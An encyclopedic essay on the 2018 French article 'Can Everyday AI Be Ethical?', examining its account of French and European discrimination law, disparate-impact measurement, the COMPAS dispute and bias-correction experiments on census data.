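# "Can Everyday AI Be Ethical?": the 2018 article by Philippe Besse and co-authors

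## The article, its two versions and French discrimination law

"Can Everyday AI Be Ethical?" is the English title of a 2018 French article about algorithms that help banks, employers, hospitals and courts make decisions about people. Three of its authors are statisticians: Philippe Besse and Jean-Michel Loubes of the University of Toulouse, and Aurélien Garivier of the École Normale Supérieure de Lyon. The fourth, Céline Castets-Renard, is a professor of law at Toulouse Capitole University. They ask what *loyauté* ("fairness" in their English title) could mean for a decision based on a statistical prediction, and compare what statisticians can measure with what French and European law required at the time.

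Besse, Castets-Renard and colleagues released two versions of the article in 2018. The preprint, *L'IA du Quotidien peut elle être Éthique*, appeared in October, and the journal version, *L'IA du quotidien peut-elle être éthique*, appeared in the December issue of *Statistique et société*, a magazine of the French Statistical Society. Most of the text is identical, but the authors changed their account of discrimination law, so the two versions differ on whether French law protects groups at all.

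The article grew out of a national debate on the ethics of digital technology. The Digital Republic law of 2016 had given the CNIL, the French data protection authority, the job of organising it. CNIL's *Événement de lancement du cycle de débats publics sur les enjeux éthiques* (2017) records the opening on 23 January 2017, where the authority's president, Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, said the subject would be algorithms because they touch every sector of daily life and frighten the French. Besse, Castets-Renard and Garivier submitted a contribution on the fairness of algorithmic decisions. The 2018 article expands its fourth section, with Loubes as a new co-author. It also follows a talk at a theme day of the statistical society in March 2018, according to the editorial in Statistique et société's *À propos de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2018).

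In the same month, a commission led by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani published a report on AI that the government had ordered. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, already provided for a "data protection impact assessment", in which a company works out the risks its processing poses to people's personal data. Villani's commission proposed adding a "discrimination impact assessment" that would look at groups as well as individuals. Besse and colleagues respond to this proposal by asking what such an assessment would measure. They also remark that the report omits a large American literature on the question, which goes back to the 1970s.

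The experiments on the Adult Income data, a standard set of American census records, come from a separate 2020 paper by Besse, Eustasio del Barrio, Paula Gordaliza, Loubes and Laurent Risser. Neither version of the article includes them.

### Learning a decision from past cases

The article is about statistical learning, which means fitting a decision rule to past cases so that it predicts new ones with few errors on average. For example, a bank might have records of 50,000 old loans, showing each borrower's income, occupation and years in the job, and whether the borrower repaid. The bank's statisticians set 10,000 loans aside and use a program to search the other 40,000 for the rule that best links the borrowers' details to default. They then test the rule on the 10,000 loans they set aside, and the share of wrong predictions is their estimate of its error rate. When someone applies for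 a loan, the bank uses the rule to calculate a risk score from the applicant's details. If the score is above some cut-off, the bank refuses the loan or charges more for it.

According to Besse and colleagues, statistical models in the tradition that Ronald Fisher founded in the 1930s served mostly to explain, for example whether a drug works or whether tobacco causes harm. Since the late 1990s a second family of methods has developed, including decision trees, random forests and neural networks, which are judged only by how well they predict. These methods often have a great many parameters, and the more they have, the more data they need. Besse and colleagues therefore link the success of AI to the habit of recording everyone's messages, purchases and movements.

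Besse and his co-authors blur the distinction between predicting decisions and predicting events. They write that the training data contain mainly decisions people have already made, but in their examples the program predicts an event, such as a default or a relapse into crime. A bank that trains its program on loan officers' past decisions will copy their prejudices directly. Training on repayment avoids this direct copying, but the bank sees repayment only for people to whom it lent, so the officers' choices still determine who is in the data.

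The article covers only algorithms that use personal data and whose decisions seriously affect people, in banking, insurance, health, employment, justice and policing. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward (the example given is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program), and the sequential methods that online shops use to choose offers, because less is at stake there. It also leaves out data confidentiality and obstacles to competition. *Éthique & IA au quotidien*, the slides for the article by Besse, Castets Renard and colleagues, also excludes transhumanism, the technological singularity and the loss of skilled jobs.

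For the decisions that remain, the authors translate fairness into three requirements:

1. The decision must be free of discriminatory bias against minorities and groups that the law protects.
2. A human being must take responsibility for it and be able to explain it in terms the person concerned can follow, as a doctor does with a patient.
3. It must be as accurate as possible, in the interest of the person concerned "and/or" of the community, and so must come from the best available prediction.

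The third is unusual on a list of ethical demands, and it reflects who wrote the list. For a statistician, a decision based on a bad forecast is unfair to whoever gets the wrong result, however evenly the errors are spread. How much error is tolerable depends on the use. Besse and his co-authors observe that a 30% error rate does not have the same significance when Netflix recommends a film as when a court weighs a prisoner's risk of reoffending. But the "and/or" hides a difficulty, because a prisoner who would not reoffend has an interest in release while the public has an interest in caution, and a single error rate does not determine how to weigh the two.

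### Where the bias comes from

An algorithm of this kind reflects its training data, so Besse and colleagues look for the source of bias there. Sometimes the sample does not represent the population, as in genome-wide association studies, in which researchers compare the genetic variants of many people to find those that go with a disease. A 2016 article in *Nature* by Popejoy and Fullerton showed that most of these databases come from people of white European ancestry. The risk factors that doctors estimate from them will therefore very probably be much less precise for a patient of African or Asian ancestry. Besse and colleagues add that such patients can currently expect nothing from genomic medicine. Their evidence clearly points to harm for these patients, but it does not support so strong a claim, since a less precise estimate can still be of some use.

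A perfectly representative sample would still reflect the other problem, bias in society itself. If women earn less than men, an accurate sample of borrowers will show it, and a rule that rewards income will favour men. Deleting the column for sex does not help much. The authors point out that shopping habits, opinions on social networks and location data can reveal what the column contained, even when nobody set out to recover it. Deleting the column also makes it harder to check the rule for bias.

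The third mechanism is the self-fulfilling prediction. Suppose two people each borrow €10,000 over five years. The bank's score marks one as safe, and she pays 4% interest, or about €184 a month. It wrongly marks the other as risky, and at 9% he pays about €208. The higher instalment makes him more likely to default. If he does, the bank records another correct prediction, which it uses to train the next version of the rule. The authors describe the same loop in prisons: an inflated risk score delays release, longer detention weakens the prisoner's ties to society, and the risk of reoffending rises. They cite Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) on such effects. This mechanism is worse than the other two because an ordinary accuracy test will not reveal it, since the later data match the prediction.

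The authors call a decision *loyale* if it is based neither on a person's membership of a protected minority nor on "explicit or implicit" knowledge of sensitive data. They admit that this is probably the hardest point to clarify. A strict reading of "implicit" would rule out almost any credit score, because income, occupation and address carry some information about sex or origin. The law of indirect discrimination is roughly meant to supply the principle needed to separate acceptable uses of such variables from unacceptable ones.

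### What the law forbids

Both versions start from the penal code. Article 225-1 defines discrimination as any distinction between people on one of a long list of grounds, including origin, sex, pregnancy, health, disability, age, political opinions and religion. Article 225-2 makes it an offence to discriminate on one of these grounds by refusing someone a good, service or job, disciplining or dismissing them, or obstructing their business. The penalty is three years in prison and a €45,000 fine. The list of grounds has since grown, and the wording in force from September 2022, reproduced in Foucher's *Article 225-1* (2023), also includes whistle-blowers.

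Two of the grounds, place of residence and particular vulnerability due to a person's economic situation, look odd to anyone who knows the American debate. American critics attack the use of postcodes as a stand-in for race, whereas French law protects place of residence in its own right. Economic vulnerability is close to what a credit score is supposed to detect.

The penal code deals with the treatment of a person. The other relevant text is *LOI n° 2008-496 du 27 mai 2008*, which Parliament passed to bring French law into line with European directives. Its first article defines indirect discrimination as a provision, criterion or practice that appears neutral but is liable to put people at a particular disadvantage on one of the listed grounds. The definition does not depend on intent. It exempts a rule that is objectively justified by a legitimate aim, if the means are necessary and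 appropriate. For example, a bank that lends only to people with permanent full-time contracts applies the same condition to men and women. If far fewer women hold such contracts, the bank has to show that the condition helps it avoid defaults and is needed for that purpose.

The law applies to public bodies and private firms, and it forbids indirect discrimination in employment, social protection, health, education and access to goods and services. It therefore covers most of the algorithms the article discusses.

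### What changed between the preprint and the journal

In the preprint, Besse and colleagues quote the two articles of the penal code but do not mention the 2008 law. They write that French law takes only an individual approach to discrimination ("La loi française ne concerne qu'une approche individuelle"). They later say that European Community legislation also recognises only individual cases.

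This was wrong when they wrote it. A 2001 law had already brought indirect discrimination into French law, as the political review Contretemps notes, and the directives behind the 2008 law date from 2000 to 2006. The mistake also appears on the authors' slides and in the English translation. *Can Everyday AI be Ethical* makes the superseded claim that "French law only addresses an individual approach".

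In the journal version, Besse and colleagues quote the 2008 definition in full and add a paragraph on systemic discrimination, meaning unequal results that emerge from many people's conduct, whether or not anyone intends them. They drop the sentence about European legislation and now say only that French law puts more weight on the individual approach. They keep part of their earlier criticism in the conclusion, where they write that, in contrast to the United States, no characterisation or measure of indirect discrimination "n'est rentrée dans la jurisprudence" (has entered the case law).

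The journal version does not fully correct the preprint's error. Shortly after quoting the legal definition of indirect discrimination, it states that the law does not spell out the definition or characterisation of indirect discrimination, presumably meaning that the law contains no numerical threshold. Even so, its claim that courts have no standard for measuring discrimination against groups is much better than the preprint's claim that the law does not prohibit such discrimination.

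### Did the courts have a yardstick?

In May 1991 Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez lost their jobs in Britain after about fifteen months. Neither could claim for unfair dismissal, because British law required two years of continuous employment first. They argued that this condition discriminated against women because fewer women than men could meet it. The High Court found that the rule affected more women but that the statistics did not prove a disproportionate effect. The Court of Appeal found indirect discrimination. The House of Lords then asked the EU's court in Luxembourg what the legal test was.

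In *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment* (1999), usually known as *Seymour-Smith*, the European Court of Justice held that the national court must check whether the statistics show that a "considerably smaller percentage of women than men" can satisfy the condition at issue. If they do, there is indirect discrimination unless the state proves an objective justification, and mere generalisations about encouraging recruitment are not enough. The court's own summary, *The Court of Justice clarifies the concept of indirect discrimination* (1999), describes comparing the proportions of men who can and cannot meet the condition with the same proportions for women. The national judge must then assess whether the figures are valid and how large the disparity is.

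A measure of indirect discrimination had therefore entered the case law, at least at the European level, nineteen years before the article, and the European court's rulings on EU law bind French judges. The court did not set a threshold. In the case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the two-year condition. According to *Role of statistics and other data*, part of the *Handbook on European non-discrimination law*, the court indicated that these figures did not prove that a considerably smaller percentage of women than men met the condition, but that a lesser gap could also count if it stayed fairly constant over a long period.

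Women met the condition at 0.89 times the rate of men, which is above the 0.8 that American practice uses as a warning line. But 31.1% of women failed the condition, against 22.6% of men, so women were about 38% more likely to go without protection. The disparity looks mild or serious depending on which ratio is used, and the court did not say which one judges should prefer.

The journal's claim is therefore too strong, but a weaker form of it holds up well. Besse and colleagues state that form in both versions: there are too many statistical definitions of discrimination, and no known legal basis for choosing among them. *Seymour-Smith* narrows the choice to a comparison of proportions and then leaves it to the judge. This test of the claim has two limits. First, the case concerned equal pay for men and women, whereas the later definition in the 2008 law requires only that a rule be liable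 to cause a "particular disadvantage", which need not involve statistics. Second, a ruling from Luxembourg does not show that French judges have used such figures. If "jurisprudence" means only the decisions of French courts, *Seymour-Smith* cannot refute the claim.

### Who has to prove it

The authors also claim in both versions that the victim must prove discrimination. This is misleading about cases in civil and administrative courts. Under article 4 of the 2008 law, as it stood in May 2018, the claimant presents facts from which a court can presume discrimination. The defendant must then prove that the measure has objective reasons unrelated to discrimination. A similar rule in the labour code applies to job applicants and employees; its text is in French Business Law's *Article L1134-1*.

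The special rule does not apply in criminal courts. The explanatory notes to the bill, in the Assemblée nationale's edition, say this is because the rule could not override the presumption of innocence, which has constitutional rank. The authors' claim therefore holds for the penal code, with which they begin, but not for the 2008 law, which they added for the journal without adjusting the conclusion. They also cite the need to prove an intention to discriminate as a further obstacle. They are right that this is awkward when an algorithm makes the decision, but the requirement applies in criminal proceedings, whereas the definition of indirect discrimination is based only on effects and justification.

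The shift in the burden of proof may not help a rejected borrower much, because she still has to produce the first facts. She knows that the bank turned her down, but not how many women and men it accepted. Article 4 allows the judge to order any investigation the judge considers useful, which could include obtaining the bank's figures. In 2018 French law also let an anti-discrimination association with at least five years' standing sue on behalf of several people with the same grievance against the same defendant, and seek both an end to the practice and damages (actions against employers had their own rules). An association can collect dozens of refusals, or send in matched pairs of applicants to see who is accepted. For an algorithm that handles thousands of cases, the facts that raise the presumption of discrimination will usually be the acceptance rates of different groups, and the parties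 will then argue over how to compare them.

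## Measuring discrimination by an algorithm

Associations detect biased landlords and employers with a method lawyers call situation testing. Two people who match in everything relevant and differ only in the trait under suspicion apply for the same job, flat or loan. If just one of them succeeds, that trait is the likely reason. Besse and colleagues explain that, for a job, the tester answers an advertisement with two CVs, sent at different times, that differ only in the candidate's name, sex or age. One CV must come from a sincere applicant, and the tester alters only the competing one.

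### From nightclubs to test samples

French courts came to accept this kind of evidence through cases about nightclubs. The anti-racism association SOS Racisme sent groups of young people to two clubs, Le Pulp and Le Contact, where the doormen admitted the visitors of European origin and turned away those of North African origin. Collet-Askri (2003), in *La Chambre criminelle valide le testing comme mode de preuve, serait-il déloyal*, reports the excuses that those turned away were not regulars and had no membership or student card. The same was true of the Europeans who were let in. Comparing two groups in this way can show that the stated reason for a refusal is false, which cannot be established from the refusal alone.

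The appeal court in Montpellier refused to consider the test because it thought the method unfair. On 11 June 2002 the Cour de cassation (2002), France's highest court for such cases, overturned that decision. It held that criminal judges may not exclude evidence merely because a party obtained it illegally or unfairly, and must weigh it after both sides have argued about it. A test is therefore admissible, but defendants can still challenge it. In this case they objected that the groups did not match, because the European group had two women and a man while the others had two men and a woman. In 2006, according to a minister's reply published by the Assemblée nationale, Parliament wrote the practice into the penal code as article 225-3-1. Discrimination is now an offence even if the victim applied only to expose it.

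Besse and his co-authors give the right date and principle for the June 2002 ruling but wrongly attribute it to the case of the Pym's, a club in Tours. The ruling concerns the other two clubs. They may have been thinking of a September 2000 judgment, which Collet-Askri cites as the first to accept testing. That case came on appeal from the court in Orléans, which covers Tours, and a bailiff had watched the test.

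Tests that use invented applicants are a weaker basis for a prosecution. The campaigner Samuel Thomas, a former vice-president of SOS Racisme, testified to the Assemblée nationale's *Mission d’information sur l’émergence et l’évolution des différentes formes de racisme* (2020) that prosecutors had issued a note barring actors from carrying out the tests. Thomas said the government relied on this note when it withheld the results of its own tests from the prosecutor.

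An algorithm is much easier to test for discrimination than a person. Besse and colleagues start from Themis, a program that automatically tests other software for discrimination, and propose a simpler test. The statistician switches each person's recorded sex in the test sample, leaves the other columns unchanged and runs the algorithm again. If someone's decision changes, sex is the only possible cause. Besse and colleagues regard even a handful of such people as clear victims, whether or not the number is statistically significant, and as a source of costly lawsuits for the company. They are right to set significance aside here, because a significance test accounts for chance in sampling, which cannot explain why a fixed program changes its decision when only the recorded sex changes.

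The swap's weakness is that it changes only a person's recorded sex. Suppose a bank's algorithm favours unbroken careers. A woman who spent three years at home with her children still has that gap in her record when the statistician relabels her as a man, so her score may not change. If the algorithm does not use sex as an input, the swap cannot change any decision, and the algorithm passes the test no matter how few women get loans.

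One could also compare a rejected applicant with her "nearest neighbours", the people whose records most resemble hers. But the authors point out that these neighbours may belong to the same protected group, and the bank may have wrongly refused them too. The authors therefore compare whole groups instead.

### Comparing two groups

Suppose 50 women and 100 men apply for a loan:

| | Accepted | Refused | Total |
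|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| Men | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The bank accepts 28% of the women and 40% of the men. Besse and his co-authors list four simple ways to compare the two rates:

- The risk difference subtracts one from the other: 0.28 − 0.40 = −0.12.
- The relative risk divides them: 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70.
- The relative chance divides the refusal rates: 0.72 / 0.60 = 1.20.
- The odds ratio divides the relative risk by the relative chance: 0.70 / 1.20 = 0.58.

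The two ratios in *Seymour-Smith*, 0.89 and 1.38, are a relative risk and a relative chance. There are many further measures, including differences in means, regression coefficients and mutual information. Besse and his co-authors choose the relative risk, mainly because it is in wide use, and call it by its American name, disparate impact:

DI = P(Y=1 | S=0) / P(Y=1 | S=1)

Here Y=1 is a favourable decision, S=0 is the protected group and S=1 is everyone else. A ratio of 1 means both groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate. Under the American four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of discrimination, and the bank in the example is below that threshold.

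The article traces the rule to the Californian justice system in 1971, but *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) attributes it to the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission, an agency rather than a court. The threshold is a convention and was not derived from a theory of discrimination. A low ratio does not settle the case, because an employer can argue that its criteria are necessary to the business. This defence resembles the "objective justification" in the French definition of indirect discrimination.

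### How much a small sample can show

If the bank had accepted four more women, the ratio would have been 0.90. With so few applicants, chance alone could produce a difference of that size. One procedure tests whether the two acceptance rates differ significantly, and another compares the ratio with 0.8. The article cites Peresie (2009), who warns that the two procedures can contradict each other.

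In *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018) propose reporting a range instead of a single number. They record whether each applicant is a woman, a man, an accepted woman or an accepted man, coding each of the four answers as 1 or 0. The ratio depends only on the averages of these four variables. By the central limit theorem, the averages are approximately normally distributed in a large sample, even though each entry is 0 or 1. The delta method then approximates the ratio, a curved function of the averages, by its tangent at the observed point. This tangent is a linear combination of the averages, so the ratio is also approximately normal, and a formula gives its spread.

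For two groups the formula reduces to a short calculation. In the example, the standard error is

0.70 × √(36/(50 × 14) + 60/(100 × 40)) ≈ 0.18

and the 95% interval is 0.70 ± 1.96 × 0.18, or about 0.35 to 1.05. The data are compatible with a bank that accepts women at a third of the men's rate and with one that treats both alike. The four-fifths rule flags a disparity that this sample cannot establish. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would shrink to about 0.59 to 0.81. That would establish that the rates differ, but still not quite that the true ratio is below 0.8.

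The 2018 article presents the method as free of any assumption of normality. The data need not be normal, but the method treats the estimate as approximately normal, and this approximation is rough with only 14 accepted women. Calculating the interval on the logarithm of the ratio, a common alternative, gives 0.42 to 1.16. The conclusion is the same here, but the bounds are not exact enough for a court to treat a value just past 0.8 as decisive.

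Besse and co-authors use the German Credit data, a standard set of real loan records, where the ratio by origin is 0.77 with an interval of 0.68 to 0.87. They conclude that discrimination by the bank "can not be shown", because the ratio is not significantly below 0.8. But the whole interval lies below 1, so the data do show unequal rates. Their own formal test would also go against the bank, because it assumes that the ratio is at or below the threshold unless the data refute this, which a ratio of 0.77 cannot do. The outcome therefore depends on whether the accuser must prove a ratio below 0.8 or the bank must prove a ratio above it. Statistics can measure the uncertainty, but the law has to decide which side bears the burden of proof.

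### Equal rates, unequal errors

An algorithm with a good ratio can still be unfair in other ways, such as by making more errors for one group than for another. Besse and colleagues give the example of face recognition, with error rates of around 30% for women of African ancestry and 1% for men of European ancestry. They suggest that the training photographs contained too few African women. The figures resemble those in *Gender Shades* (2018), for which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify people's sex from photographs. If the figures come from that study, they measure errors in classifying sex, not in identifying people.

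Even equal acceptance rates and equal error rates do not rule out discrimination. Suppose a bank accepts 70 of 100 women and 70 of 100 men, and makes 20 wrong decisions in each group. Among the women, 80 would repay, and the bank accepts 65 of them along with 5 who would default. Among the men, 60 would repay, and it accepts 55 of them along with 15 who would default. A woman who would repay therefore has an 81% chance of a loan, compared with 92% for a man who would repay.

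Equality of opportunity, a criterion from a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, rules this out. It requires the same true positive rate in both groups, so men and women who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one. Equality of conditional accuracy is another name for a stricter criterion, equality of odds, though Besse and his co-authors say that other works use it for equality of opportunity. Del Barrio and colleagues define equality of odds as equal true positive and false positive rates. A bank that satisfied only equality of opportunity could still lend to a much larger share of the men who would not repay than of the women who would not.

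"Positive" means whatever outcome the program predicts, good or bad. In *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, Charpentier (2022) uses it for the occurrence of a risk. In one of his examples, 2 of the 7 people without the outcome get a positive prediction, so the false positive rate is 29%. Of the 6 people with the outcome, 5 get a positive prediction, so the true positive rate is 83%. In criminal justice, a false positive is someone the program marks as dangerous who does not reoffend.

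### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The company Northpointe, now called Equivant, calculates it from a detailed questionnaire. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news site ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Counting medium and high scores as a prediction of reoffending, their data give these figures:

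| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision (share of those flagged who reoffended) | 63% | 59% |
| Wrong predictions overall | 36% | 33% |

ProPublica called the score biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score.

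According to Besse and colleagues, Northpointe replied that the scores had similar distributions in both groups, so the disparate impact was not significant, and that the overall error rates were similar. The data support the second claim but not the first, since 41% of Black defendants had a low score, compared with 65% of white defendants, a ratio of 0.63. Besse and colleagues had already found a low ratio in their July paper on confidence intervals, which shares two authors with this article. Comparing white defendants with all others, they got 0.71, with an interval of 0.68 to 0.74. The whole interval is below 0.8, although they describe the level of discrimination as low.

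Northpointe's actual defence is in the title of its 2016 report, *COMPAS Risk Scales: Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity*. Accuracy equity means that the score separates reoffenders from others about equally well in both groups. Predictive parity means equal precision, so people with a high score should be equally likely to reoffend whichever group they belong to. The precision was close in the two groups, at 63% and 59%.

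Alexandra Chouldechova, an American statistician, showed in 2017 why both sides could be right about the numbers. Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of a group that reoffends. The program correctly flags a share p × (1 − false negative rate) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people who do not reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

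FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)

For Black defendants, the false positive rate is 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45%. For white defendants, it is 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23%. Suppose Northpointe's score had a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% for both groups. The first factor would still differ, so the false positive rates would be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. As long as the base rates differ and the predictions are imperfect, no score can equalise the precision and both error rates across the groups.

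The identity does not prove Besse and his co-authors' conclusion that the imbalance must work against African Americans. Northpointe could keep the precision at 60% and both false positive rates at 26% if the score missed about 63% of the Black reoffenders and 40% of the white ones. That imbalance would favour Black defendants. Under the defence that the article attributes to Northpointe, the group that reoffends more can even have the lower false positive rate. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people reoffend in one group and 400 of 1,000 in another. If the score flags 450 people and misclassifies 350 people in each group, the false positive rates are 30% in the first and 33% in the second. The impasse comes from equal precision, which the article leaves out of its account of Northpointe's case.

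The base rates are calculated from arrests, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51% and 39% reflects policing. The identity holds for arrests either way, but that does not make arrests a fair measure of behaviour.

Besse and his co-authors think the debate should have started with the quality of the prediction. They put the score's error rate at 30 to 40% and argue that this largely discredits it, whatever the balance between groups. They also cite a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, in which people recruited online, with no legal expertise, predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. A simple linear model with two variables did too. "Discredits" seems slightly too strong to me if it rests on the error rate alone, because COMPAS was wrong for 35% of the people in ProPublica's data, while predicting that nobody would reoffend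 would have been wrong for 45%.

The comparison with untrained people is more damaging, because a court that pays for a score expects better predictions than untrained people could make. Neither comparison measures how often judges are wrong without the score.

### Two repairs and their price

A statistician who finds a bias can change the rule or the data. To change the rule, she adds a penalty to what the program minimises while it learns, which is normally the number of errors on past cases. The penalty grows with the statistical link between the predictions and the sensitive variable, and a weight sets how much it counts. With a weight of zero, the penalty has no effect. A large weight weakens the link but makes the predictions less accurate.

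An analyst can repair the data by making the two groups look alike before any program uses them. Suppose a woman who earns more than 70% of other women has €2,200 a month, and a man who earns more than 70% of other men has €2,800. If the groups are the same size, the analyst could give both an income of €2,500 and do the same at every other rank. Each person keeps their place within their own group, but income no longer reveals sex. Besse and colleagues present this as a guarantee that no algorithm trained on the repaired data can reproduce the bias. The guarantee holds only if the analyst aligns all the columns jointly, because combinations of columns can still reveal sex if she repairs each one separately.

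The second repair is also hard to reconcile with the article's definition of a fair decision as one made without knowledge of sensitive data. To repair a new applicant's income, the bank has to know the applicant's sex and treat the same salary differently for a man and a woman. With a penalty, the bank can limit its use of applicants' sex to training.

Both repairs aim to make the decision independent of the sensitive variable, a condition the authors call total fairness. In the loan example, the bank could easily equalize acceptance rates by drawing lots among the 36 women it refused and accepting six of them. This would bring the ratio to exactly 1 without identifying any more women who would repay. In their July paper, Besse and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrary changes of this kind satisfy the criterion.

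Either repair makes the rule predict the training sample less accurately, so the authors want the statistician to control error and discrimination together. How much the lost accuracy matters depends on what the sample records. A rule that predicts repayments less accurately leads to more defaults or more good borrowers refused. But if the sample records the decisions of prejudiced loan officers, some of the lost accuracy only means that the rule copies those decisions less closely.

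## Tests on the Adult Income data

The 2018 article warns that deleting the column for sex does little to remove bias, but gives no experimental evidence. Two of its authors, Besse and Loubes, later ran an experiment with del Barrio and two other statisticians. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) describes how they trained four kinds of model on American census records and tried five simple remedies for the bias they found. The journal version appeared in *The American Statistician* in 2022.

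### The data and the models

The Adult Income data come from the 1994 US census and cover 48,842 people and 14 variables, including age, education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Besse and colleagues treat this as a stand-in for a credit decision, with a high income as the favourable outcome. The stand-in is loose because a real bank usually knows an applicant's income and wants to predict whether she will repay.

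Before training anything, Besse and colleagues merged small categories, reduced ethnic origin to Caucasian or non-Caucasian, and dropped columns that largely repeated others. One dropped column was family relationship, which includes values such as "husband" and "wife" that reveal many people's sex. They also say they deleted missing data, but their counts of 16,192 women and 32,650 men add up to all 48,842 records in the dataset. In *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) report 45,222 records after cleaning.

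The four models range from simple to opaque:

- Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability.
- A decision tree asks a short series of questions about each person, in this case at most five.
- Gradient boosting combines many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
- The neural network has four layers of artificial neurons.

Besse and his co-authors used ten-fold cross-validation. They split the data into ten parts, trained each model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been used once for testing. Gradient boosting was the most accurate model, with 87.4% of predictions correct, and the neural network was the least accurate. Because 24% of the people in the data have a high income, predicting a low income for everybody would be right 76% of the time.

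### The gap in the data

In the data, 1,769 of the 16,192 women and 9,918 of the 32,650 men earn more than $50,000. That is 10.9% of the women and 30.4% of the men, and the disparate impact ratio is

(1,769 / 16,192) / (9,918 / 32,650) = 0.3597

The standard error, by the same short formula as in the loan example, is

0.3597 × √(14,423/(16,192 × 1,769) + 22,732/(32,650 × 9,918)) ≈ 0.0086

which gives a 95% interval of 0.3428 to 0.3765. Both results match the figures that Besse and colleagues report. For ethnic origin they find a ratio of 0.6006, with an interval of 0.5662 to 0.6350. With so many people, chance cannot explain either gap.

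The intervals assume that each row is an independent random draw from the population. The census supplied a sampling weight for each person, but Besse and his co-authors dropped it because they found its meaning unclear. The ratios therefore describe the people in the file, and the true American figures for 1994 may have been somewhat different.

Besse and colleagues write that both variables "generate discriminations". At this stage, though, nobody has decided anything about these people, and the ratio only compares their incomes. Some of the gap may come from employers who underpaid women and some from differences in hours or occupation, but the ratio cannot separate these causes.

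### Trained models widen it

All four models produced a lower ratio than the 0.36 in the data. Minimising errors can have this effect. Suppose 30% of the women and 60% of the men in some occupation have a high income, and nothing else in the data helps predict income. A program makes the fewest errors if it predicts a low income for every woman and a high income for every man. This lowers the ratio from 0.5 in the data to 0 in the predictions.

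The models in the experiment had more information, so the effect was milder. They were all better at recognising low earners than high earners. This gap was wider for women, so the errors tended to favour men.

The result for ethnic origin is less uniform. Three models lowered the ratio and the decision tree did not, although Besse and colleagues write that the models reinforced discrimination "in all cases". But in their conclusion, they write that ethnic origin "does not lead to a severe bias". They probably mean that the models added little to the existing gap, since a ratio of 0.60 is far below the 0.8 threshold they use elsewhere. They run the remaining experiments for sex only, with logistic regression, the decision tree and gradient boosting.

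### Four remedies that change little

Besse and his co-authors also trained the models on equal numbers of men and women, and got very similar results. The full data contain twice as many men as women, so they picked 16,192 men at random to balance the numbers. The similar results are to be expected. Balancing corrects for having too few women to learn from, but it doesn't change the difference in incomes, because a random half of the men still contains about 30% high earners.

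They next removed the column for sex, and the ratio and the accuracy stayed almost the same. They attribute this to the program reconstructing sex from the other variables, and conclude that "social determinism" is stronger than the presence of the column.

The result is convincing, but the explanation goes further than the experiment, because Besse and colleagues did not test how well the remaining columns predict sex. The program may not need to infer anyone's sex. If women in the data work fewer paid hours and hold fewer managerial jobs, a rule that uses only hours and occupation will predict fewer high incomes for them. Deleting the sex column fails either way, and Le Quy and colleagues warn that deleting every column that correlates with sex could make the data much less useful for prediction.

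The experiment on situation testing is the most original of the five. Besse and colleagues take a trained model f and build a second one that runs f twice for each person, once with the recorded sex and once with the opposite sex, and keeps the better result:

g(x) = max(f(x, woman), f(x, man))

Changing the recorded sex cannot change the output of g, because g takes the maximum over both sexes. A company could therefore use g and pass every swap test. Yet the ratio hardly changed, because a swap alters only the recorded sex. The accuracy also stayed about the same.

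The authors suggest that a better test would also change the variables that depend on sex. For the woman with a three-year gap in her career, the tester would look for the man she most resembles, who may have no such gap. They cite a 2020 method called FlipTest that matches people in this way. But someone has to decide which differences between men and women the tester should carry over, and a bank could object that the gap is relevant to repayment.

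The fourth remedy was to train one model on the women and another on the men. This raised the ratio in every case without much effect on accuracy, and it helped logistic regression and the tree more than gradient boosting. But it did little more than bring the predictions closer to the gap already in the data. A separate model learns how income varies among women, few of whom have a high income.

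### A lower cut-off for women

The only remedy with a large effect was what Besse and colleagues call positive discrimination, which meant deliberately treating men and women differently. Each model gives everyone a score, roughly the probability of a high income. They kept the usual cut-off of 0.5 for men but lowered it for women until the ratio in the training data was close to 0.8, then used that lower cut-off for women in the test data.

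| | Women's ratio | Accuracy, decision tree | Accuracy, gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one cut-off | Below 0.36 | 0.8523 | 0.8738 |
| Separate models | Slightly higher | 0.8532 | 0.8731 |
| Lower cut-off for women | Near 0.8 | 0.8340 | 0.8517 |

More than doubling the ratio added about 18 errors per 1,000 people for the tree and 22 for gradient boosting. That increase seems small for such a change, but the average doesn't show whom the errors affect. Besse and his co-authors report that false positives among women clearly increased, and that "more than half of the predictions that should have been false" for women were true.

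Taken literally, this means that over half of the women with low incomes got a favourable prediction, which cannot be right. There are 14,423 such women, so the model would have made more than 7,200 errors on them alone. Gradient boosting made only about 7,240 errors on the whole population, which would leave almost none for the 32,650 men. The plot of women's false positive rates also has an axis labelled only up to 0.4.

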